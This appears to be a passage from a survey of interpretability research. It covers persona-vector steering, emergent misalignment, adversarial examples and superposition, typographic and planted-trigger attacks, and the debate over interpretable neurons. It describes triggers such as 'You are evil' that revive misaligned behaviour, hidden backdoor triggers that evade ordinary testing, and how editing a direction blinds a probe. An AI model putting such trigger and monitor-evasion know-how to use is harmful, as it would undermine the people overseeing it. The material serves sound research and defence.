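Inoculation prompting is a similar method that needs no vector. Developers add an instruction such as "You are evil" during training and remove it afterwards. Grant and colleagues compared the two methods on malicious text written entirely in capitals, adjusting them so that each preserved about half of the harmless habit of using capitals. The evil scores were similar, at 37.5 with the vector and 31.5 with prompts. The vector was much better at reducing a trait the model already had. Prompts did better in some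 other tests, including one on Llama-3.1-8B, where the evil score was 0.9 with prompts and 55.8 with the vector. On Qwen2.5-7B, the vector did little to stop the model from learning to make things up.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds that persona vectors appear early in a model's original training and that these early vectors can steer the finished chatbot. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) argues that traits don't behave like sliders, because some are already part of a model's normal behaviour and others are hard to capture with the usual method for finding a vector.

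*The Assistant Axis* (2026) uses a direction for a chatbot's normal, helpful character, which can drift during long or emotional conversations. Its method, activation capping, sets a minimum strength τ along that direction:

**h′** = **h** + max(0, τ − **h** · **v**) **v**

If τ is 1 and **v** is (1, 0), then the vector (3, 4) stays the same and (−2, 4) becomes (1, 4). The edit therefore does nothing while the model behaves normally. Capping reduced the harmful behaviour in replays of conversations where the model had reinforced delusions or encouraged suicidal thoughts, but these were selected case studies in which a person or another model played the user. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that minimums set using English don't carry over to other languages, so a company would have to check each language it supports.

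### Steering against a plain request

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with simpler ways of controlling a model. They took 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and tried to make two Gemma 2 models include each one while responding to unrelated instructions. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is their harmonic mean, which is zero if any rating is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 3 / (½ + ½ + 1) = 1.5.

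| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, the best fine-tuning method | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a common fine-tuning method | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both detection and steering | 0.543 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |

Prompting controlled the model's output far better than the steering methods did, and with every steering method, the model got worse at following instructions as the steering got stronger. But a direction that steers poorly can still detect a concept well. The difference between averages scored 0.942 at detecting concepts, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 for prompting and 0.695 for sparse autoencoder features.

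Wu and colleagues acknowledged that bad labels were part of the problem. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) named features by matching them to the tags people put on online forum posts, such as "baseball". Using the best matches, they got steering scores close to LoRA's in several forums, but prompting was still better. They describe steering with features as "controlled damage" to the model, which makes steering less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm what a feature does.

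*AxBench* measures how well a method adds something a user could ask for, such as baseball in a poem. The hiring models were biased even when told to ignore race, so the case for editing them doesn't depend on whether editing adds content better than a prompt does. The benchmark does show that anyone proposing an edit should first try a prompt, and that a feature with a readable name may not control the model well.

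### Effects on other behaviour

An edit can change behaviour unintentionally. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, fine-tuned three models on examples of flattery or invented facts, with and without preventative steering. Varying the steering strength barely affected MMLU accuracy or coherence, but it did change how often the models refused harmful requests.

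With the strongest steering against invented facts, the share of attacks that succeeded on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fell from 72.3% to 4.4% in Qwen2.5-7B. The tendency to invent facts fell much less and stayed at 70% or more in all three models. Much of the drop in successful attacks may just reverse earlier damage, because the examples of invented facts had already made the models less likely to refuse.

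Steering against flattery had mixed effects on safety. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. Qwen2.5-14B was slightly safer on one test, but on another it complied with 59% of unsafe requests, up from 42%. Each figure comes from a single run, so some of the smaller differences may be noise. A team that checked only MMLU and coherence would have missed even the large differences.

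### Hiding a problem or curing it

If developers edit a model only while it is running, its weights still contain the fault, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without the edit. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) points out that this kind of steering doesn't prevent a misaligned model from emerging in the first place. The edit may also correct only part of the fault. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), steering a misaligned Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty made it more honest than the original model on one test, but only reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, compared with zero for the original model.

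Changing the training doesn't necessarily solve this. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes models trained on insecure code that ordinarily behaved well. Telling them "You are evil" easily brought the bad behaviour back, and telling them that they wrote insecure code sometimes did too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which three production mitigations left models misaligned only in response to certain triggers, some of which were entirely harmless prompts. A company that tested such a model only with ordinary questions could wrongly conclude that it was safe.

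One reply is that a mitigation can reduce a fault even if it hides what remains. In the work by Dubiński and colleagues, the mitigations did reduce how often the triggers caused misbehaviour. Another reply is that a sufficiently hostile prompt can make many models misbehave, so the edited model should be compared with a suitable baseline. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* provides this comparison for early stopping. Hostile prompts brought back some misalignment in models whose training had stopped early, but at rates similar to those of models trained on secure code.

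After training a model with preventative steering, Grant and colleagues removed the added vector and examined the model's activations. The protected model was further from evil along the persona vector than the original model, which suggests that the trait was weaker and not just dormant. However, they measured only one direction, and much of the remaining evil behaviour disappeared when they changed the model's general instructions. A test with different instructions from those used in training could therefore make the protection look more complete than it was.

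Removing a direction also interferes with monitoring it. After the edit, **h** · **v** equals b for every input, so a probe along **v** gives the same score whether the model is being honest or deceptive. Developers can avoid this by reading the activations before editing them or by running the probe on an unedited copy.

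## Predicting failures on altered inputs

Engineers can remove a shortcut only after someone has found it, and some failures are hard to find because the inputs that trigger them look normal. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network misclassify it, although a person would still classify it correctly. In one common test on photographs, an attacker may change each colour value by at most 2 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers who understood a network well enough should be able to predict which alterations will change its answer.

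### How tiny changes add up

Suppose a linear model has 1,000 inputs, and every weight is either 0.1 or −0.1. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises the output by only 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, but together the 1,000 changes raise it by 1.0. If the model labels a picture "fox" whenever the output is above zero, a picture that scored −0.6 now scores 0.4 and is labeled "fox".

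Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the output by about 0.03 (√1,000 × 0.001). A model can therefore handle noisy pictures well and still fail on a deliberately altered one.

A deep network has no single weight for each input, so the attacker has to work in small steps. A common attack, projected gradient descent, repeats this update:

x ← Π(x + α · sign(∇L))

Here ∇L lists how fast the network's error changes with each input, and taking the sign keeps only the direction of each change. The step size is α, and Π trims any change to the inputs that exceeds the attacker's limit.

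Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2015 that this kind of accumulation explains adversarial examples. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues reply in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) that accumulation explains why attacks are easy to compute, but not why a network is more sensitive to some directions than others. There are two main explanations for this difference, one based on the data and the other on how networks store features.

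### Patterns that people can't see

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that adversarial attacks exploit real patterns in the data. Suppose a classifier separates dogs (y = 1) from cats (y = −1), and f(x) is the strength of some feature in picture x. The feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if that average stays above zero even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture. If the average for ears is 0.8 and an attacker can lower it by only 0.1, ears are a robust feature. If the average for a faint texture is 0.2 and an attacker can lower it by 0.5, the texture is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards the use of both features because it only counts correct answers.

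To test whether such fragile patterns exist, the researchers used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training picture imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as something else, then gave it that label. A picture of a dog, for example, might be labelled "cat". To a person, most of these pictures looked mislabelled. The researchers trained a new network on them and tested it on normal photographs with correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing.

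The alterations may also have changed the visible features slightly, and a later analysis found that a little of the accuracy could come from this. A second version of the experiment addresses this by giving each class one fixed new label, so that all altered dogs, for example, were labeled as cats. A network that learned from ears and tails would then call a normal dog a cat. The new network still classified 43.7% of normal images correctly, which is hard to explain unless the invisible patterns carry real information about the classes.

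The account also explains why an attack on one network often fools a separately trained one, since both may have learned the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five types of network on the altered pictures. The original network's adversarial examples most often fooled the types that had learned most from those pictures.

If a network relies on patterns that mean nothing to people, a faithful explanation has to include them, and people won't understand it. By contrast, people could see the fox detector's yellow marker once they looked in the corner. Ilyas and colleagues warn that methods designed to produce tidy explanations may hide the patterns that people can't understand.

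Other researchers question what the patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if the patterns were as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Some attacks don't use such patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs", blind spots in one set of weights.

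### Features that share neurons

The other account is based on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, as in the earlier example of cat, chair and bread. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles. This causes interference, where a feature that is present also slightly activates the features whose directions overlap with its own.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

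Neighbouring corners of a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 gives each of its neighbours a false reading of cos 72° ≈ 0.31. The network can remove this error by subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative results to zero. But if both neighbours of an absent feature are present at full strength, its false reading is 0.62, and 0.31 is left after the subtraction. This seldom happens by chance when features are rare, but an attacker can arrange it. In a large layer, each overlap may be tiny, but many can add up. If 500 features each overlap with a target by 0.05, strengthening each by 0.02 raises the target's reading by 0.5.

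Elhage and colleagues called their evidence for a link between superposition and adversarial examples preliminary. Gorton and Lewis (2025) tested the link in both directions in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 neurons and varied how often the features were present. Rarer features led to more superposition, and networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped where the network stored features as opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. When they trained networks to resist attacks, superposition fell. In one comparison, interference in an ordinary network was about twice that in a resistant one.

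Nobody knows how to change superposition directly in a realistic network, so for ResNet18, an image classifier, Gorton and Lewis could test only how resistance to attack affects superposition, not the reverse. They trained sparse autoencoders on versions of ResNet18 with different levels of resistance. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more resistant versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. Attacking the images also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351, as one would expect if the attack worked by activating many features at once.

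The autoencoder result doesn't settle which account is right. If a resistant network stops using fragile patterns, it has fewer features to store, so less superposition might also follow from the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis can also explain why a new network can learn from the mislabelled pictures, because in their account an attack combines many useful features that happen to interfere.

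Stevinson and colleagues made a more exact prediction. In a small linear network, they proved that the most effective change δ for turning class j into class k satisfies

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Wₑ is the matrix of weights that turns inputs into activations, and wⱼ and wₖ are the directions the network uses as evidence for the two classes. The attack changes each input in proportion to how much that input pushes the activations from j towards k, so anyone with the weights can calculate the attack without searching for it. The attacks found by projected gradient descent pointed in almost the same direction as the predicted ones, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97 (1 means identical). When the network had as many dimensions as classes, so that no classes had to share dimensions, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

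The same theory predicts when an attack will transfer to another network. If features often occur together in the data, separately trained networks have to arrange them in similar ways. Attacks transferred 98% of the time when the data fully determined the arrangement, and 5% of the time when features occurred independently.

In realistic image classifiers the results are weaker. The researchers reduced one network's activations to two numbers just before it chose among the ten CIFAR-10 classes. An attack that made the network classify a truck as a car also made "ship" more likely and "horse" less likely, as predicted from the overlaps between the class directions. Across attacks, the correlation between predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten numbers, one per class, it fell to 0.16, although the two-number network was also much less accurate (58.7% against 89.3%). Strongly penalising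 large weights during training raised the correlation to 0.79, so interference can matter even in a network whose activations were not deliberately reduced.

Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, not that it is necessary, which seems right. Their formula works well where they can read every feature from the weights, but in a deep network they would first have to find the features in the earlier layers. The two accounts are compatible. A pattern can be real and still fragile because of how the network stores it, and the same pattern might be robust in a network with more room to store it.

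### A paper label that fooled CLIP

Inspecting neurons has helped researchers predict a failure that people can see. CLIP is a vision model that OpenAI announced in early 2021 and trained to match pictures with their captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) looked for what most strongly activated its neurons. One neuron responded to spiders, the written word "spider" and Spider-Man. Another responded to piggy banks and, OpenAI reported, to the string "$$$".

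This suggested that writing on an object might change what CLIP saw, and handwritten labels on household items often did. To measure the effect, the researchers printed a word eight times on each of 1,000 photographs and counted how often CLIP switched to the class they were aiming for:

| Text added | Target class | How they found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | inspecting neurons | 95.4% |
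| shark | great white shark | searching class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | inspecting neurons | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | inspecting neurons | 36.4% |

The text changed only 7% to 8% of the pixels. Inspecting neurons helped here, because a search through class names would never have tried "meow". But Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had already noticed that it was learning to read, and anyone who knew that could have tried a label without inspecting neurons. The neurons were more useful for explaining why the labels worked.

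Such attacks still worked on systems built after the original CLIP that combine a similar vision model with a language model, though less well when the language model was larger. *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (2025) describes a defence that needs no retraining and improves resistance by up to 19.6% on pictures with added text. The researchers also released versions of CLIP that are less sensitive to writing. These might suit a product that sorts photographs, but probably not one that has to read road signs.

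### Planted faults

A success like the one with CLIP doesn't show how often inspection would find a failure. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) therefore tested how well different tools helped people find 12 faults that the researchers had planted in an image classifier. Each fault linked a trigger to a wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Four were styles that covered the whole picture, such as the texture of elephant skin. The other four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which could make the network answer "cicada".

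The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods on pictures that contained a patch, and checked whether the heatmaps highlighted it. Most did not clearly outperform an edge detector, which uses no information about the network. The test was generous because a real investigator, like the hospital that bought a model, might not have a picture containing the trigger.

Feature synthesis doesn't need such a picture. It starts from noise or a random image and repeatedly changes it to raise the network's score for a chosen class, in the hope that the trigger will appear. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing methods and two new ones. One of the new methods takes a synthetic patch, searches a collection of natural images for those that produce similar activations, and keeps the ones that are most effective at making the network misclassify. People can usually name a natural image more easily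 than a synthetic one.

Researchers showed the output of nine methods to 1,000 people, in groups of 100, and asked them to pick each trigger from eight options. Random guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The best methods beat that, but no method helped people identify the triggers more than half the time overall, and none worked for style triggers. Showing the output of all nine methods together gave the highest average, though the advantage could have been due to chance. Making images for neurons inside the network helped less than making them for the network's final answer.

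Real investigations would be harder still. The researchers knew which class each fault produced and made images for that class, while an investigator would have to check all 1,000 classes and would not be given eight possible triggers. Casper and colleagues add that planted faults tend to create unusually strong links between trigger and answer. But they tested only 12 faults and used one kind of survey, so a tool that did badly might still be useful elsewhere. The most successful methods came from research on attacking networks, which suggests that looking for failures and looking for explanations can be much the same work.

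### Robust networks are easier to read

Training can also make a network harder to attack. In adversarial training, the procedure first looks for the worst allowed change δ to each example, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed version:

minimise the average of max L(x + δ, y)

Here L is the error, and the maximum covers every change within the limit. This discourages the network from relying on fragile patterns, since an attacker can alter them to indicate the wrong answer.

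Networks trained this way tend to be easier to interpret, although that isn't the aim of the training. Ilyas and colleagues cite earlier work in which the gradients of robust networks looked more meaningful to people, and Gorton and Lewis cite work by Engstrom and colleagues in which individual neurons more often matched concepts people understand. Researchers apply the same plain gradient method to robust and ordinary networks, so the clearer gradients must reflect the networks themselves, unlike the outlines produced by guided backpropagation.

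Both accounts of adversarial examples predict this effect. A network that ignores invisible patterns has to use visible ones, and a network with less superposition has more neurons to spare for single features. (Researchers disagree about how often neurons have a single meaning at all.)

Making a network robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs and takes much more computation during training. If some photographs can be classified only by a faint texture, a network that ignores the texture will get some of them wrong. Gorton and Lewis think this tradeoff may be unavoidable if superposition is the main cause of the vulnerability, because superposition lets a small network perform like a larger one. Ilyas and colleagues are less pessimistic. They describe an artificial problem where one classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, and only adversarial training finds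 it. Photographs and X-rays may not be like that, so engineers have to measure the loss of accuracy on their own data.

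## A shared vocabulary among researchers

Networks trained to resist attacks seem easier to interpret partly because more of their neurons match concepts that people can name. But a name helps a field only if researchers use it for the same thing. Lipton complained that researchers used even the word "interpretability" for several different goals.

Suppose one team reports that an image model has a "striped" feature. A second team with the same model should be able to find that feature from the description, and both teams should be able to predict which new pictures will activate it. Strengthening it should also change the model's answers as the name suggests, for example by making "zebra" more likely. A name can pass one of these tests and fail another. The label "vehicle repairs" suited a feature in general text, but the same feature fired on heart valve replacements in Ahsan and Wallace's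 hospital records.

### Starting from a word

One approach is to choose the word first and then look for it in the network. Kim and colleagues introduced a way to do this in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). They wanted explanations in terms that people already use, because, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) puts it, pixel values don't correspond to the high-level concepts people understand. For "striped", the method works as follows:

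1. Collect photographs of striped objects and a set of random photographs.
2. Run the network on both sets and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to the boundary between them is the concept activation vector, **v**.

So far this is an ordinary probe, which shows only that the layer contains information about stripes. To find out whether the network uses that information to recognise zebras, researchers take each zebra photograph x and calculate how its zebra score would change after a small step along **v**:

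S(x) = ∇h(**a**) · **v**

Here **a** is the list of activations for that photograph, h is the zebra score, and ∇h lists how fast the score changes with each activation. Suppose the layer has two neurons, ∇h is (2, −1) and **v** is (0.6, 0.8). Then S = 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a step of length 0.1 would raise the zebra score by about 0.04. The researchers then count the photographs for which S is positive:

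Concept score = (zebra photographs with S > 0) / (all zebra photographs)

If moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 80 photographs out of 100, the concept score is 0.8.

A score of 0.8 means little until it is compared with the scores of random directions. Zebra photographs resemble one another, so ∇h may be similar for most of them. If ∇h is close to (2, −1) for every photograph, the direction (1, 0) scores 1 and (0, 1) scores 0, whatever those directions represent. Researchers therefore test statistically whether the score for "striped" differs from the scores of random directions. If random directions often reach 0.8 too, the result isn't evidence about stripes.

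The score also ignores the size of the effect, so a concept that barely raises the zebra score in 80 photographs gets the same 0.8 as one that raises it a great deal. Because S describes the effect of a tiny step, it may not predict what happens when someone removes the stripes altogether.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes further problems that matter when two teams compare results. Concept vectors can be inconsistent across layers, meaning that no vector in one layer has the same effect as a given vector in another. Two teams that each report a score for "striped" may therefore have measured different things if they chose different layers. Concept vectors can also be entangled, so that moving towards one concept also moves towards another. Finally, they can depend on where the concept appears in the picture, because the method turns the layer into one long list of activations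 with separate entries for each position. The vector can therefore give stripes in the centre more weight than stripes at the edge.

### Labels written by language models

Researchers who collect examples of a concept, such as photographs of stripes, have to choose the concept first. With neurons and sparse autoencoders, they start with a huge number of unnamed units. They now have language models read the passages that activate each unit most strongly and write a label for it.

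Neuronpedia, a website that publishes such labels, includes one that a small Gemini model wrote for a sparse autoencoder feature in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. The label is "James Haley or names like James+last name", and a reader can't tell from it whether the feature represents one man, everyone called James, or something in between.

To score a label, researchers give it to another model along with new text, and that model predicts how strongly the unit will fire on each token. They then compare the predictions with the real activations. Suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the predictions are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 2. The real activations average 2, and their squared distances from that average add up to 80. The squared errors of the predictions add up to 16 + 4 = 20, so the label explains 1 − 20/80 = 75% of the variance. Researchers also use this measure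 for natural language autoencoders.

In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 label all the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the labels explained more than half the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. The result helped persuade researchers to stop trying to interpret models one neuron at a time.

A low score doesn't show why a label fails, though. The unit may have no simple meaning, the labelling model may have failed to find its meaning, or the predicting model may have misapplied the label. *NeuronScope* (2026) proposes giving several labels to a neuron with several meanings. It sorts the passages that activate the neuron into groups and writes an explanation for each group. A neuron that responds to both poetry and dice would get two precise labels instead of one vague one. This should improve predictions,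 but researchers need to report how many labels they used, since a long enough list could describe any neuron.

Labels also tend to describe what makes a unit fire and leave out what it does next. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's automatic label doesn't mention John. Someone who read only the passages where it fires might decide that it has two unrelated meanings and miss the single meaning that its effect reveals.

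### Retraining the dictionary

Two teams can share a name for a feature only if both find it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the random starting values. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features and were trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, different runs shared only 30% of their features.

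Paulo and Belrose saw the same problem in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several autoencoder designs. Autoencoders with the sparsity penalty Σ|fᵢ| were more stable than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features and sets the rest to zero. They conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

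Features that don't reappear in another run may not matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated each feature's chance of having a close match in another run. The features likely to have a match carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict text. The unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text.

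Some unstable features also come back in a different form. Suppose part of a model's activations lie in a plane and spread out evenly in all directions. One autoencoder might divide the plane into north, south, east and west, and another into north-east, south-east, south-west and north-west. No direction in the first set matches any in the second, but both sets describe the same plane. In artificial data where they knew the right answer, Gerasimov and colleagues found that autoencoders reliably recovered the group of directions but not the individual ones. In such cases, researchers would do better to name the plane than the individual directions.

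Leask and colleagues raised a different difficulty in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They asked whether features are basic units that can't usefully be broken down further. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first, and it often split a feature into several simpler ones. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into features that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

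Researchers have also moved features from a large dictionary into a smaller one. Some could replace similar features already there. Others improved the reconstruction when added, which means the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Researchers therefore can't assume that a small dictionary is complete or that the features in a large one are basic.

Dictionaries are still useful. One may have a single feature for a concept that another splits into many, and both can be right, but people who compare features need to know which dictionary each came from. A report about an "Einstein feature" therefore has to specify the model, the layer and the dictionary. Neuronpedia's page for the James feature does this, so anyone can look up the same feature, even if they disagree with its label.

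### The dispute about single neurons

Neurons have an advantage as a shared vocabulary because they are part of the model, so everyone who downloads it gets the same ones. Researchers only have to agree on what each neuron does. For several years most researchers thought this was hopeless, but Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that it isn't.

Cammarata helped establish the view he now rejects. He co-wrote the 2020 paper that presented a neuron that responds to both cats and cars as an example of unrelated concepts sharing a neuron, and he started the OpenAI project that produced the 1.7% figure.

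Cammarata's new estimate comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B and counts "poles" instead of neurons. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two totals, so its activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive. Each sign is a pole, and the two can have different meanings. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely connected things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he can't yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%.

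Cammarata reinterprets the cat and car neuron in InceptionV1, an image model from 2014, as one such case. He looked again at the pictures that activate it to find what they shared besides the objects in them. He now thinks the neuron detects a V shape, like a cat's pointed face or the front of a car seen at an angle. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate it, while round shapes suppress it. A revision to the essay on 30 October clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the common element.

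Cammarata explains other mixtures by how neurons develop during training, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and later still "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

He blames InceptionV1's design for the rest of its hard-to-interpret neurons. When he retrained the model with later improvements to its architecture, keeping the same size and training data, people could easily interpret 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer. Earlier researchers had been able to interpret almost none. If this result holds up, superposition was the wrong explanation for that model, although it may still be right for others.

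### What counts as one job

Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and researchers have to decide whether those responses are part of the same job.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the definition is too loose and that several examples in the essay still have multiple meanings, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He has a point, because a good label has to rule something out, and an investigator who can choose any common theme can find one for almost any collection. Cats and cars, for example, are also both things that people keep at home. The V shape is a better explanation because it also covers pool tables and bullet trains and fits the neuron's negative response to round shapes.

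The rise from 1.7% to 90% isn't a like-for-like comparison either, as thezvi points out, because the two figures come from different models and standards. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a closer comparison, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and judged that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Sampling error could shift that estimate by about 4 percentage points, but most of the difference from 1.7% could still come from the change of standard and better tools. The old standard was harder to meet because it required a label that predicted the neuron's activations, rather than just a recognisable theme.

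In November, Cammarata's colleagues published a more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). They define a neuron's role by its place in circuits. They trace which earlier neurons make it fire and which later neurons use its output, then group similar cases into "modes". Most neurons in the model they studied have either a single mode or one that matters far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. They accept that some neurons do have several meanings.

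They also tested written descriptions of the neurons:

- A judge model that read a description could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description alone. This undid 73% of the damage that they considered repairable.
- From a description, they could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

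The first result is the weakest, because random text is easy to rule out. A judge could recognise passages about Colorado in this test even if the description were too vague to exclude Utah. The repaired damage is better evidence, since it shows that the description captures something the model uses. But this result covers only strong activations, which the researchers say are easier to describe.

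### Checking the claim on other models

Tigges and colleagues argue that weak activations hardly matter. For each token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of the neuron activations they were studying and set the rest to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. They measured this in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and sends each token to only some of them.

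inneratom-ai (2026), a pseudonymous group, repeated the measurement on 23 models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in error and calculated how many neurons each model needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose with size in every family that doesn't use experts, though only by a factor of 1.4 in the Granite family.

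The group also questions the 7.8% figure. Tigges and colleagues had left untouched one expert that processes every token. When that expert is included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12% for the same rise in error.

Experts may also make neurons look more specialised than they are. An expert that receives only text about geography will have neurons that seem to specialise in geography. In two models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with a simple clustering program instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The group hasn't tried this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token.

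The group could run these checks within weeks because Tigges and colleagues had defined "sparse" by a procedure and a number. "One main job" has no such definition yet. The group says it will next test the 90% claim with a study of labels.

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, used a different standard and looked at what neurons add to the model's output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. A neuron could still have different meanings in different texts, so this doesn't confirm Cammarata's figure. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which would help researchers avoid the inconsistency that affects concept vectors.

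Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026) tests whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen by their descriptions and effects generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons need no extra training, so they could be convenient to try first.

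Reactions to the essay were mixed. One OpenAI employee thought it might be remembered as a major moment in scientific history. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), citing an article in *MIT Technology Review*. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. The later papers make it more than a hunch, but so far they support the narrower claim that many strong activations have short descriptions that predict them reasonably well.

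### Words that people don't have yet

Cammarata mentions a neuron for the feeling of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive version, a feeling English has no word for. The blog post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* argues more generally that a network might be built from basic variables, most of which don't match any concept people can easily interpret.

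Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and machines should develop new words together. Some words would teach a machine a precise human concept, and others would let people refer to a concept that only the machine has. They think a good new word should be general enough to use in many contexts but specific enough to convey something precise.

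One group of researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary. A model stores each token as a list of numbers, which it looks up whenever the token appears in a prompt. For each new word, the researchers created a list and trained only those numbers, using examples of responses with the property they wanted. The rest of the model stayed fixed, so it behaves as before when nobody uses the new words. One word controlled the length of the model's responses, and another made them more varied.

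These two words show that the method can control a model, but not yet that it helps people understand one, because people already have the concepts of length and variety. A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), goes a little further by asking the model to explain a new word in ordinary language. The researchers then replace the word with the explanation in a prompt and check whether it has the same effect. This check is sensible because Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly described how it adds numbers. Sometimes the model offered a synonym that produced the same behaviour even though people saw no connection to the new word.

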